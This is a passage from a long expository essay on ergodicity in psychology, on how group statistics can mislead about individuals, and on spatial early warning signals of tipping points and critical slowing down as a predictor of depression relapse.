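Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic. In a 2019 letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried objected that this condition is too strict. Their main example is a clinical trial that randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo.

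Suppose a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 10 points, while people's usual levels range from 120 to 170. The process is not ergodic because people's averages over time differ, so the group's average level doesn't describe each person's. But random assignment gives the treated and untreated groups a similar mix of usual levels, so the treated group ends up about 10 points lower, which is also the change within each patient.

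This works for every patient only because the drug affects everyone equally. If it didn't, the trial would give an average that might fit nobody, as with the schoolchildren who responded in opposite ways. Adolf and Fried therefore limit the claim to the average person and add that the effect must be stable over time.

The correlations are also of limited use to a therapist choosing a treatment. Therapists treat phobias by having patients face what they avoid, expecting the fear to fade. Fisher and colleagues found that fear and avoidance were only weakly related in the average person and unrelated in some, and they want researchers to test whether those people benefit from the treatment. The idea is reasonable, but daily ratings don't test it, because someone whose fear and avoidance rarely rise together from one day to the next might still become less afraid after weeks of treatment.

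The disagreement is narrower than the opening claim suggests. Fisher and colleagues describe a continuum of cases and recommend checking how far each group result applies to individuals. Adolf and Fried also want researchers to examine instability over time, which can mislead them even when they follow one person. For example, a person's energy and stress might both fall from morning to evening, yet energy might be lower on stressful days. A single correlation over all the ratings would blend a positive relation within days with a negative one between days.

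### Mental abilities over half a year

Intelligence research depends heavily on comparisons between people. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor called *g*. This pattern between people does not imply that a person who has a good day on one task will do well on the others that day.

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested how well group patterns describe individuals, using data from 101 adults aged 20 to 31. The participants completed nine tasks in about 100 sessions, over 197 days on average. The tasks measured perceptual speed, working memory, and memory for events or lists. The correlations across people came from separate tests before and after this period.

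Schmiedek and colleagues measured how far each person's own correlations were from the correlations across people, using a distance that is zero when two sets of correlations are identical. The average distance was 5.90, while chance alone would have produced about 0.85. Even the participant whose correlations were closest to those across people differed by more than chance would explain. For comparison, the correlations across people were 0.80 away from a model in which the three abilities are unrelated, and 11.36 away from one in which they are a single ability.

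They then tried to predict each person's score on one task from that person's other eight scores on the same day. Once they had removed slow trends such as improvement with practice, correlations across people predicted scores on almost every task no better than the person's own average did, and sometimes worse. Correlations among the person's own scores over time worked best. But these correlations within people were poor at predicting how one person would compare with another. An employer can still use *g* to choose between applicants, because that choice concerns differences between people.

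Some of the structure did carry over. Working memory coincided with the general factor at both levels, although *g* was weaker within people.

The correlations across people changed during the study, ending 4.15 from where they began, perhaps because practised participants were solving the tasks differently. This complicates the comparison, but practice trends alone don't explain the mismatch. Removing those trends made the participants much more alike, reducing the average distance among them from 6.84 to 3.01, but their distance from the correlations across people only fell from 5.90 to 5.67.

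Removing the trends is a step towards what psychologists call conditional ergodicity. A process may fail to be ergodic because of identifiable influences, such as schooling, which differs between adults but rarely changes during adulthood, or mood, which varies from day to day. If researchers account for these influences and what remains is homogeneous and stationary, patterns in the remainder will be the same across people as within one person over time. Adolf and Fried note that how well group patterns describe individuals depends on how many influences must be removed and whether the remaining comparison still means anything.

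Schmiedek and colleagues could not test conditional ergodicity directly because they had adjusted how long each item appeared in the memory tasks to suit each participant. This compressed the differences between people in the daily sessions. The most thorough way to remove lasting differences between people is to subtract each person's own average, which requires repeated measurements. A researcher with only one measurement per person must instead know which characteristics produce the differences and have recorded them.

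### Opposite signs in the brain

Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, found reversals in a much larger sample. They analysed brain scans of 4,423 young people doing a task that required them to press a button quickly but hold back if a stop signal appeared. A stop signal appeared in 60 of the 360 trials.

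People who took longer to stop had less activity in many brain regions during successful stopping. But when the same person took longer than usual to stop, activity in several of those regions was higher. Five of the 14 brain networks in the study had clear associations in opposite directions between people and within a person. Using the pattern across people to predict activity in these five networks on a person's slow trials would therefore get the direction wrong.

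Mistry and colleagues used a model to estimate the stopping time on each trial, because the time it takes to cancel an action can't be observed when the action never happens. Errors in the model could distort the within-person result. But ordinary reaction times, which they observed directly, also showed some reversals. Most of the effects across people were small, so the evidence is stronger that the within-person and across-person results differ than that any particular region is strongly related to stopping.

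Patterns found by following people over time also differed between people. Mistry and colleagues split participants into two groups, of 1,936 and 2,487 people, by whether they came to expect a stop signal more or less as trials without one accumulated. In half of the networks, stopping time and activity were related in opposite directions in the two groups. The average within-person pattern is still an average across people, so it may describe one group badly.

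### Do older children show what younger ones will become?

Child development is closer to the ecologists' problem, because researchers often compare children of different ages to infer how one child grows up. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) examined several kinds of correspondence in four studies. The broadest study tested 425 participants, aged about 4 to 17, on two occasions roughly a year apart.

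| Question | Before adjusting for age | After adjusting for age |
|---|---|---|
| Do children keep their rank in deductive reasoning? | 0.858 | 0.210 |
| Do they keep their rank in attention? | 0.303 | 0.047 |
| How strongly do abilities go together across children, on average? | 0.541 | 0.155 |
| How strongly do one-year changes in abilities go together, on average? | 0.147 | 0.055 |
| Are the same pairs of tasks the most closely related in both cases? | 0.498 | 0.809 |

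All the figures are correlations, and the last three rows are also adjusted for gender. The first row shows how age differences can make ranks look stable. A 16-year-old will probably still reason better than a 5-year-old next year, so ranks in the whole group hardly change, but among children of similar age, this year's rank predicts next year's poorly.

The last row measures a different property from the two above it, so the results don't conflict, though they may seem to. Suppose three pairs of tasks have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 across children, while changes in the same pairs have correlations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two patterns match perfectly, but every correlation between changes is half as strong. In the real data, a snapshot showed fairly well which tasks tend to change together, but it overestimated how strongly they do.

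Unreliable measurement may account for some of that exaggeration. A change score contains the errors of two tests, and Demetriou and colleagues found change scores very unreliable for working memory and spatial reasoning, which would weaken any relation between changes. Each child was tested only twice, so they also had to compare changes across children rather than calculate correlations within each child.

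Ergodicity also implies that children's averages over time should draw closer together in long records. In the broadest study, the spread of these averages for attention grew by 45%. In a second study, of 268 children aged about 4 to 11, it shrank by 35%. The shrinkage is weak evidence of convergence because averaging two noisy scores tends to narrow the spread anyway, and two tests are too few to show whether the growth would have lasted.

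Demetriou and colleagues used a model to extend these two studies to ten rounds of testing. They acknowledge that the generated rounds add no independent evidence, since they largely reproduce what the model assumes. Their two remaining studies used further real measurements. In one, with three yearly tests, the children who changed broadly in the first year were not those who did so in the second. In the other, children aged 5 to 7 trained their attention over 30 sessions, and abilities were much less closely related within a child than across children.

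### How often researchers check

In *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024) searched a year of articles in three leading journals for statements that apply group results to individuals without checking ergodicity. They found such statements in the vast majority of articles. The statements were most common in cognitive psychology, which the researchers attribute to the field's interest in mechanisms that everyone is supposed to share.

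An unchecked conclusion may still be true, because a particular statistic may carry over from the group to individuals anyway. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) provide more direct evidence of error. Most researchers they surveyed thought that claims based on group effects described most participants in a study. But in published experiments, McManus and colleagues found claims that described only a minority of the participants, sometimes a tiny one.

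### From people to other units

The same arithmetic applies to firms and countries as to people. Lasting differences between firms affect a correlation in the same way as lasting differences in mood between people. With random assignment, the average effect across a group of firms can also describe the average firm, provided the effect is stable.

A study of moods gives no evidence about whether correlations vary two to four times as much from firm to firm as from snapshot to snapshot. The people in Fisher and colleagues' samples were mostly reporting fluctuations over days or weeks, while a firm adopting a technology also moves through stages. In that respect the firm is more like a child whose abilities are still developing, and for children the match between group and individual patterns depended on which statistic the researchers compared.

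Firms are also harder to measure repeatedly. The average participant supplied 130 ratings in a month. Collecting that many measurements of a firm from quarterly reports would take more than 32 years, and by then the firm might have merged, split up or replaced its entire staff. Measuring its teams every week would be quicker, but treating differences between teams as changes in the firm over time would be another substitution that needs its own test.

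Firms and countries also influence one another more than people who fill in questionnaires separately do. If a hundred firms copy the same competitor or buy the same software, their responses may look alike for that reason. They then provide less independent evidence than a hundred unconnected people, and their agreement may disappear when the competitor or the software changes.

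## What does the spread across units say about slowing recovery?

The variance across units, like a correlation across people, mixes lasting differences between them with day-to-day changes within each one. Rising variance over time is one of the two standard signs of critical slowing down. An analyst without long records might hope to find this sign in the spread of many units on a single day.

### Lasting levels and fluctuations

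Suppose each unit fluctuates around its own level mᵢ. Shocks push it away and recovery pulls it back:

dxᵢ = −λ(xᵢ − mᵢ)dt + σ dWᵢ

Here λ is the recovery rate, σ is the strength of the shocks and dWᵢ is the random push during a short time dt. A deviation shrinks to 37% of its size in one time step if λ is 1, and in four steps if λ is 0.25. The equation is a continuous version of the model Scheffer and colleagues use, with e^(−λ) as the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step.

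Let s² be the variance of one unit's fluctuations over time. Shocks add σ² to it per time step, while recovery removes 2λs². The two balance when

s² = σ² / 2λ

If σ² is 2, each unit's variance is 1 when λ is 1 and rises to 4 when λ falls to 0.25.

A snapshot records one value of mᵢ plus a fluctuation for each unit. If the levels have variance τ² and the units fluctuate independently, the expected variance across units is

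variance across units = τ² + s²

With τ² = 20, the variance across units rises from 21 to 24, an increase of only 14%, even though each unit's own variance has quadrupled. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that the expected spread is exactly the sum of a part from the units' levels and a part from their fluctuations, even when the units influence one another in a network.

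A rise of 14% is easy to miss. If values follow a bell curve, a variance V estimated from n independent units has a standard error of V√(2/(n − 1)). With a different sample of 100 firms in each survey, the difference between the two variances would have a standard error of about 4.5, which is more than the expected rise of 3. Each survey would need about 900 firms for the rise to equal two standard errors. Surveying the same 100 firms twice, far enough apart for their fluctuations to be independent, would reduce the standard error to about 2.1, because each firm's level would be the same in both surveys.

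Without lasting differences, the spread would rise from 1 to 4, and 100 firms would be plenty. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for skilful spatial and temporal tipping point early warning signals*, simulated this favourable case with ten points in space that all had the same equilibrium and external conditions. They compared runs that moved toward a tipping point with runs in which conditions stayed constant, to test how well rising variance or autocorrelation distinguished the two.

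When the points did not influence one another, warning signals calculated across them worked better than signals calculated from the time series of their average. The time-series signals were useful only if the system responded about ten times faster than conditions changed, but the signals across points still had some value when the two rates were about equal. The signals across points also gave fewer false alarms when the system was moving away from the tipping point.

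Neither method worked when conditions changed much faster than the system responded, partly because fluctuations need time to grow. If λ suddenly fell from 1 to 0.25 in the example above, each unit's variance one step later would be only about 2.2, still rising toward 4.

### Measuring the same units twice

The other standard sign of slowing is rising autocorrelation. An analyst could look for it by measuring every unit again one time step later and correlating the two waves across units. The levels contribute to this correlation as well:

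correlation between waves = (τ² + e^(−λ)s²) / (τ² + s²)

When λ falls from 1 to 0.25, each unit's autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78, but the correlation between the waves falls from 0.970 to 0.963. An analyst who expects slower recovery to raise the correlation between the waves would conclude that recovery had, if anything, sped up.

The correlation is high because units with high levels are high in both waves, and only the fluctuations keep it below one. Slower recovery makes the fluctuations last longer, which raises the correlation, but it also makes them larger, which lowers it. The second effect is stronger in this example unless τ² is below about 6.5.

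Subtracting each unit's first value from its second removes the levels. If the waves are T steps apart, the variance of these changes across units is

variance of changes = 2s²(1 − e^(−λT))

When survey waves are one step apart, the variance of the change between them rises from 1.26 to 1.77 as recovery slows. When they are ten steps apart, it rises from 2.0 to 7.3, because slow deviations have had time to build up. Over a very short gap T, the variance is close to σ²T, which doesn't depend on the recovery rate λ. A second survey taken soon after the first therefore mostly measures the latest shocks, and learning about recovery requires a longer gap.

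### Shocks that hit every unit

So far each unit has had its own shocks. A shock that raises every unit by the same amount changes their average but not the distances between them. If a share c of each unit's fluctuation variance comes from such common shocks, then

variance across units = τ² + (1 − c)s²

With c = 0.6, the spread across units rises only from 20.4 to 21.6 as each unit's variance rises from 1 to 4. If all the shocks were shared by all units, the spread would stay at 20 no matter how slow recovery became.

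The common part does appear in the average of all units. With many units, the variance of that average over time rises from about 0.6 to 2.4. But measuring this variance takes a long record, which the snapshot was meant to replace.

Units can also move together because they influence one another. In Clarke and colleagues' simulations, the signals across points became useless once fluctuations were correlated over distances similar to the size of the whole system. The record of the average over time worked as well as before, as long as conditions changed slowly. They therefore expect the spread to be more useful for forests, where correlations are relatively short-range, than for ocean currents. If a system is both tightly connected and changing fast, both kinds of signal may fail.

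In an extreme case, the units in a network are identical, all have the same number of neighbours and reinforce one another. Masuda shows that, in a linear approximation, the variance of each unit over time then grows without limit near the tipping point, while the expected spread across units stays bounded because the growing fluctuation moves every unit equally.

Common shocks widen the spread if some units respond more strongly than others. In most real networks, units differ in how many connections they have, so the spread should eventually grow near a tipping point. But a snapshot records the common fluctuation at only one moment, when it may be small. If the fluctuation follows a bell curve around zero, its contribution to the spread has about a one-in-four chance of being less than a tenth of its average.

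Adding units does not solve this problem, because they all share the same fluctuation. Masuda shows that near the tipping point, the spread varies between snapshots with a standard deviation that approaches √2 (about 1.4) times its average, however many units there are. If the units were independent, a hundred times as many would make the estimate about ten times as precise.

### Levels that move

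The spread can also grow without any slowing, because the units' levels move apart. Suppose each unit's level rises at its own constant speed, and the speeds have variance ω² and no relation to the starting levels. After t steps,

variance across units = τ² + ω²t² + s²

If the standard deviation of the speeds is 0.5 per step and λ stays at 1, the spread rises from 21 to 25 in four steps. This is a larger rise than slower recovery caused (from 21 to 24), even though every unit still recovers as quickly as before.

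Movement can also hide slowing recovery. If the units that start lowest tend to move fastest, they catch up with the others, narrowing the spread. With a correlation of −0.5 between starting level and speed, the spread would fall from 21 to about 16 in the same four steps. Slower recovery on the scale of the earlier example would add back only 3.

Both patterns occur in simulated networks. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025) tested snapshot statistics on 35 networks with four models in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*. The models represent units that each have a low and a high stable state, an epidemic, species that help one another, and genes that regulate one another. They changed either the strength of the connections or an outside stress until the first unit tipped. They counted a statistic as successful if it rose more steeply near the tipping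 point than far from it, or if it fell at first and then clearly rose.

The variance across units succeeded in 54.3% of cases. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, had the highest success rate, 76.3%.

MacLaren and colleagues trace many of the successes to the units' levels. In the model with two stable states, well-connected units receive more input from their neighbours. When the researchers raised the stress, these units were the first to come close to tipping, and their levels moved away from the rest, which widened the spread. When the researchers instead started from the high state and weakened the connections, all units received smaller and more similar inputs. Their levels converged, so the spread shrank for most of the approach to the tipping point.

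A spread that widens because the most exposed units move away from the rest may be a useful warning if the analyst knows the system works like this model. But it doesn't measure recovery, and the spread could also widen only because units are growing at different speeds.

### Subtracting each unit's own baseline

Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, propose a correction that starts by measuring each unit several times while the system is far from the tipping point and averaging the results to get that unit's baseline. In each later snapshot, they subtract every unit's baseline from its current value and take the variance of the differences.

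If the baseline is an average of ℓ independent measurements and s₀² is the fluctuation variance at that time, Masuda's result for units with independent fluctuations becomes

variance after subtraction = variance of the shifts in level + s² + s₀²/ℓ

The original differences in level, which contributed 20 to the variance in the example, are gone. The remaining spread comes from any unequal movement since the baseline, current fluctuations, and a small error in estimating the baseline. With five baseline measurements, the variance rises from 1.2 to 4.2 as λ falls from 1 to 0.25, instead of from 21 to 24.

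The table applies the method to the invented example. Its last column gives the correlation across units between two later waves one step apart, after subtracting the baselines. With no change of any kind, that correlation would be 0.47.

| What changes after the baseline | Variance across units | After subtracting baselines | Later correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ falls from 1 to 0.25 | 21 → 24 | 1.2 → 4.2 | 0.79 |
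| λ falls from 1 to 0.25, with 60% of fluctuation variance in common | 20.4 → 21.6 | 0.48 → 1.68 | 0.79 |
| σ² rises from 2 to 8, with no slowing | 21 → 24 | 1.2 → 4.2 | 0.40 |
| Levels move at different speeds for four steps, with no slowing | 21 → 25 | 1.2 → 5.2 | 0.89 |

Subtraction makes the effect of slower recovery much easier to see, even when units share most of their shocks. But stronger shocks produce exactly the same variances as slower recovery, since s² depends only on the ratio of σ² to λ. *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning* (2026) likewise lists changing noise and differences between sensors among the things that may imitate or hide a real loss of stability.

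A second wave of measurements separates stronger shocks from slower recovery, because stronger shocks don't raise the correlation between waves, but slower recovery does. It doesn't separate slower recovery from levels that move at different speeds. A unit that has moved far from its baseline is still far from it one step later, so unequal movement also raises both the variance and the correlation. To rule out unequal movement, the analyst needs to know how each unit's level would have moved without any slowing.

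### How the repair did in simulations

Bandara and colleagues tested baselines with the same four models on 40 networks. Of these, 34 came from real data, including alliances and rivalries among Montreal street gangs, and six were artificial. Each of the ten test conditions used one model and either raised or lowered the connections or the stress. In each condition, they ran the model at 100 settings and recorded one value per unit at each setting. They used the first five settings as the baseline and discarded everything after the first unit tipped.

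A signal counted as successful if it rose significantly more steeply in the later part of the record than in the earlier part, because critical slowing down should make the variance rise at an increasing rate. When connections or infection rates fell, the ordinary variance succeeded in at most 20% of networks in each of the four models. The variance after subtracting baselines succeeded in at least 85% of networks in eight of the ten conditions. It succeeded in at least 60% in the other two, which were rising stress in the model with two stable states and a rising infection rate in the epidemic model.

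Results were similar when Bandara and colleagues fed the test data from one setting at a time, as in real monitoring. Measuring only about 20% of the units worked almost as well as measuring all of them. The new signal also did better than the variance over time of a single unit in all ten conditions, even with 200 measurements of that unit at every setting. This last comparison gives the new signal an advantage because it uses data from many units, and the older method would generally also improve if it combined records from several units.

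Even with baselines subtracted, three snapshot statistics stayed unreliable, including skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Masuda explains that these statistics measure the pattern of the deviations but not their overall size, which is what slower recovery increases. Near a tipping point, the sign of the skewness can even depend on whether the shared fluctuation happens to be up or down when the snapshot is taken.

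Every simulation contained a tipping point, so these success rates show how often the method detected a real one. The researchers set the alarm threshold for monitoring so that a signal rising in a straight line with random noise would trigger a false alarm 5% of the time. But units that move at different constant speeds add ω²t² to the variance. This term steepens with time instead of rising in a straight line, so the test could detect an approaching tipping point where none exists.

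It is also unclear how much of the success came from slower recovery. In three of the four models the noise strength was only 0.001, which makes the fluctuations tiny unless recovery is extremely slow. Much of the rise in those models probably came from the units' levels moving apart after the baseline. The epidemic with a rising infection rate, one of the two hardest conditions, fits this explanation. Below the threshold at which the infection can persist, every unit's level is zero, so the signal has to come almost entirely from fluctuations.

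In these models, conditions change in the same way for all units and the levels shift fastest near the tipping point, so a signal from moving levels may still give a good warning. But firms or forests may move apart for many other reasons. Clarke and colleagues caution that when outside conditions change by different amounts in different places, the variability can change for reasons unrelated to stability.

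The best way to compare units with their baselines also depends on how the units are measured. Bandara and colleagues tried dividing by the baseline instead of subtracting it, which helps when units have different natural scales, such as the biomass of a tree species and that of an insect. But division treats a change from 1 to 3 as a tripling and a change from 50 to 52 as a 4% increase. Units with baselines near zero can therefore dominate the result, and subtraction was more reliable in the simulations.

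Either version needs several earlier measurements of the same units, taken when the system was far from the tipping point. Bandara and colleagues could arrange this because they controlled the simulations, and they leave tests on real data for future work. An analyst who starts measuring late may take the baseline when recovery is already slow. In the example, if λ is already 0.25 during the five baseline measurements and stays there, the variance after subtraction remains at 4.8 in every later snapshot, even though the units recover four times more slowly than they once did.

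## Have warnings found by comparing units held up within single units?

Psychologists studying depression have tested such a warning on real people rather than simulated units. They first found the signal by comparing people, then followed individuals for months to see whether it rose in a person before their symptoms changed.

### A signal across people

In *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination of depression*, published online in December 2013, van de Leemput and colleagues proposed that mood can have two stable states, one normal and one depressed. A long strain, such as an unpleasant job, weakens the normal state until a small upset tips the person into depression, so critical slowing down should precede the shift.

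One study followed 535 people from the general population and 93 people with depression. Participants repeatedly rated how cheerful, content, anxious and sad they felt, and the researchers later measured their depressive symptoms again. Wichers (2016) recounts in *Critical Slowing Down as a Personalized Early Warning Signal for Depression* that in both samples, people close to a change in symptoms had higher autocorrelation, higher variance and stronger links between emotions than people whose symptoms stayed much the same. According to the news site Medical Xpress (2013), people who recovered slowly from negative emotions were more likely to become depressed, while people slow to pass from positive to negative emotions tended to improve.

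In *“Critical slowing down in depression” is a great idea that still needs empirical proof*, Bos and De Jonge (2014) objected that the paper they were criticising generalised from groups to individuals. Its comparison mixed lasting differences between people with changes within a person. Fisher and colleagues later found that generalising this way was unreliable for correlations between moods.

An invented example shows how the result could arise without any slowing. Suppose each person's mood autocorrelation stays constant, at 0.5 in 100 people and 0.2 in another 100. Over the next year, 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second become depressed. Those who became depressed started with an average autocorrelation of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for everyone else. A clinic could use this difference to decide whom to watch, but not to tell when a relapse was near.

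Van de Leemput and colleagues replied that their group results were compatible with the theory of tipping points, and agreed that researchers should look for changes within individuals. "Compatible" is a fair description, because the theory would have looked weaker if they had found no difference between people, but the difference they did find also fits a theory of lasting vulnerability.

### One man's relapse

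Wichers reported the first test within a single person. The participant, a 57-year-old man who had been through several episodes of depression, had taken antidepressants for eight and a half years and wanted to stop. Over eight weeks he reduced his dose from 150 mg to zero. Neither he nor the researchers knew when the reduction would begin, so his expectations were less likely to influence his ratings.

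The patient rated his moods up to ten times a day for 239 days, 1,474 times in total, and completed a depression questionnaire every week. The reduction in his medication began on day 42 and ended on day 98. Around day 127 his symptoms rose suddenly, and he and his psychiatrist later decided that he should resume the medication.

Before the rise, the autocorrelation and variance of his combined mood score increased, as the theory predicts. The links between his moods also became stronger and more numerous. The researchers had removed slow trends in his average mood, so gradual worsening is unlikely to explain the increases.

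The cause of these increases is less clear. The researchers calculated the statistics in 30-day windows, and only four such windows fit into 127 days without overlapping. His dose was falling for 56 of those days, so withdrawal could have changed how his moods fluctuated even if he had not been approaching a tipping point. A single relapse also doesn't show how often the same increases occur in people who stop their medication and stay well.

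### Months of ratings from larger groups

Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, collected the studies that followed. Two of them were nearly as small as the first. In one, six people recorded their moods for three to six months. Signals appeared before the only sudden change in symptoms, but also in one of four people who had no such change. In the other, *An investigation of the potential clinical utility*, four people in remission answered daily questions, and one relapsed.

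The larger studies let us compare people who had a transition, meaning a large change in symptoms, with people who did not. Sensitivity is the share of transitions that a signal preceded. Specificity is the share of people without a transition who showed no signal. Each pair of percentages in the table gives sensitivity first, then specificity.

| Participants | Ratings | Transition / none | Autocorrelation | Standard deviation |
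|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk | Daily for 183 days | 26 / 71 | 24–30%, 70–76% | 30–38%, 60–67% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | 5 a day for 122 days | 7 to depression, 8 to mania / 9 | 25–36%, 75–84% | 15–38%, 67–72% |
| 42 adults in remission from depression | 10 a day for 24 days | 22 / 20 | 0%, 100% | not tested |
| 43 adults in remission from depression | 5 a day for 122 days | 19 / 18 | 37–42%, 78–94% | 26–37%, 89–94% |
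| 41 adults with depression | 5 a day for 122 days | 9 / 32 | 44%, 73% | 11%, 88% |

The ranges reflect different analysis choices, such as window length. Helmich and colleagues warn against comparing the rows too closely, because the studies used different methods. The autocorrelation figures come from sliding windows, except those in the third row, which come from a model that lets autocorrelation change gradually. In the first and last samples, that kind of model raised fewer false alarms but caught only 6 to 10% of transitions.

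No study in the table found a signal before most of the transitions. The study in the third row found no signals at all, so its specificity is perfect. Its participants gave ratings on only three days a week for eight weeks, and the gaps made the statistical model less suitable.

Small numbers also make the percentages uncertain. In the fourth row, a sensitivity of 37% is seven of 19 people, and 42% is eight. If the true sensitivity were 40%, samples of 19 people would often give values from about 20% to 60%. In the last row, 44% is four of nine people, and 11% is one.

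A year-long study of 29 people with bipolar disorder gave a more mixed result. Autocorrelation increased late in the run-up to mania. For depression, it increased during episodes but not before them, so it could have helped to recognise a depressive episode but not to predict one.

### What an alarm is worth

Helmich and colleagues point out that a signal with a sensitivity of 40% gives no warning if its specificity is 60%. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 will relapse. The signal appears in 40% of those 20, which is eight people, and in 40% of the other 80, which is 32 people. So eight of the 40 people with the signal will relapse, or 20%, which was everyone's risk before the measurement.

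In general, if a share p of people will relapse, the probability of relapse after an alarm is

p · sensitivity / [p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)]

An alarm raises the probability of a transition only if sensitivity exceeds 1 − specificity. For autocorrelation in the young adults, the midpoints of the ranges are 27% for sensitivity and 73% for specificity, so at those values the alarm was equally common in people with and without a transition. Results were better for the 43 adults in remission. With a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 86%, near the middle of their ranges, an alarm would raise the risk in the hypothetical group from 20% to about 42%. That could justify a phone call from a therapist, although 12 of the 20 relapses would still come without an alarm.

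Counting more signals does not necessarily help. *Detecting impending symptom transitions using early-warning signals* (2023) reports on the 41 people in the last row, who were starting therapy and hoped to improve. Autocorrelation rose in at least one kind of emotion in eight of the nine people who had a transition (89%), but also in 20 of the 32 who did not (62.5%). Of the 28 people with a signal, 29% had a transition, compared with 22% of all participants.

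Real-time use would probably produce more false alarms. Helmich and colleagues note that every study looked for signals after data collection had ended, when researchers already knew who had changed and when. A clinic would have to repeat the test as new ratings arrived, and each repeat could produce another false alarm. With stricter thresholds, the clinic would get fewer false alarms but miss more relapses.

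### Thirty-seven people stopping antidepressants

The strongest result in favour of the signals comes from *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* (Smit, Helmich and colleagues, 2025). The study followed 37 formerly depressed people who were stopping antidepressants and who gave an average of 524 ratings per person over four months. Its design and numbers match those of the sample of 43 in the table, of whom 19 had a recurrence and 18 did not.

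Smit and colleagues report that signals preceded recurrence in 32.9% of participants "across robustness checks", meaning repeated analyses with different settings. The figure is most likely an average over those analyses, because no whole number of people out of 19 or 37 gives 32.9%. It is the share of recurrences that followed a signal, not the share of people with a signal who relapsed.

People with a recurrence had on average more than three times as many significant signals as people who stayed well. Variance also tended to rise more in people with a recurrence, but autocorrelation did not. Smit and colleagues call this the first systematic evidence that such signals are more common before depression returns, but warn that the low sensitivity is a serious obstacle to clinical use. The signals may reflect a real process in some people and still be too rare, or too hard to detect, for a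 therapist to rely on them.

Other kinds of data have not clearly worked better. *Risk Ahead* used movement sensors in people stopping antidepressants and found at least one warning signal in half of the 16 people who had a transition. Sensors spare people frequent questionnaires, but exercise, smoking and medication also affect movement or heart rate, which can hide any slowing.

Schreuder, Wigman and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down*, asked whether the signals could at least predict if symptoms would get better or worse. They based the prediction on how positive and negative moods varied together. In the man who stopped his antidepressants, this pattern pointed toward more negative moods before his relapse. In 122 young adults, it matched the direction of change in only 34 (27.9%), which was not significantly more than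 the 20.6% expected by chance. A second version of the analysis did exceed chance, and accuracy was higher in people whose symptoms changed more.

### Substitution, transition or measurement?

One explanation for the weak results is that the original signal came from lasting differences between people, as in the example with fixed autocorrelations. Another is that depression often returns without critical slowing down. A third is that the slowing occurs but the ratings are too sparse or noisy to show it. All three can be true at once, and for different people.

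*Predicting recurrence of depression using cardiac complexity* comes closest to testing the substitution directly, because it compared people with each other and followed each person over time in the same sample. Among people reducing their antidepressants, those with less irregular heartbeats, as measured by entropy, were more likely to relapse. But the study found little evidence that heart signals changed within a person before a relapse. Lasting differences in vulnerability between people would produce this pattern. Because the study measured heartbeats, it cannot establish that the 2013 mood signal had the same origin.

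Timing is another reason to suspect lasting differences between people. Helmich and colleagues cite studies in which people with higher autocorrelation and variance had worse mental health up to two and a half years later, although other studies did not find this. A process that builds over a few weeks before a relapse can hardly explain a difference that appears years earlier.

The same gap in timing also makes a failed comparison between people weak evidence against slowing within them. *Early warning signals in psychopathology* found that instability building up within people creates hardly any differences between them. It suggests that the comparisons between people came one to three years before symptoms changed, whereas the two single-person studies it discusses found autocorrelation rising several weeks before a relapse. A snapshot taken years earlier would miss such a rise even if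 it happened in everyone.

Depression may also be one of the abrupt shifts that occur without any slowing beforehand. The death of a close friend could push someone into depression without any earlier loss of stability. Stopping a drug abruptly could remove the normal state faster than a signal can develop, and a person's usual mood could drift from healthy to depressed without becoming unstable. Helmich and colleagues cite an analysis of 126 ecosystems in which signals preceded only 13% of transitions. Substitution cannot explain such failures if the researchers followed each system over time.

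Poor measurement could also produce much of the failure, and a short calculation shows how a signal can be clear across people but almost invisible within one. An autocorrelation a estimated from n ratings has a standard error of roughly

standard error = √[(1 − a²) / n]

With five ratings a day, a 30-day window contains 150 ratings. If the autocorrelation a is 0.3, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, and the difference between two separate windows has a standard error of about 0.11. A real rise from 0.3 to 0.4 in one person would therefore be smaller than one standard error. The same difference would be easy to detect between the averages of two groups of 100 people each. Even if individuals in each group differ with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between the averages has a standard error of only about 0.02.

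Infrequent ratings further weaken autocorrelation as a warning. Suppose a mood disturbance takes two hours to shrink to 37% of its size, and this time lengthens to four hours as a relapse approaches. The autocorrelation between ratings three hours apart rises from 0.22 to 0.47, but between ratings a day apart it stays practically zero. The variance doubles at either spacing if the shocks stay the same, so widely spaced ratings can't fully explain why variance was also a poor signal.

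The mood ratings did contain some information about coming relapses. Helmich and colleagues describe a simpler method, statistical process control, which raises an alarm when a person's average mood leaves its usual range. Applied to ratings from earlier studies of warning signals, it flagged 45 to 82% of transitions toward depression and 11 to 42% of people who stayed in remission. However, an average is much easier to estimate than an autocorrelation. It may also shift because the relapse has already begun, in which case the alarm is useful but isn't evidence of critical slowing down.

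The 2013 result therefore can't be taken as proof that a reliable warning exists for individuals. It is still unclear why the warning is unreliable, because a relapse without a warning can always be explained as the wrong type of transition, and a false alarm can be explained as a transition that the questionnaire missed. Helmich and colleagues say that the hypothesis is extremely difficult to refute without a better description of how mood works.

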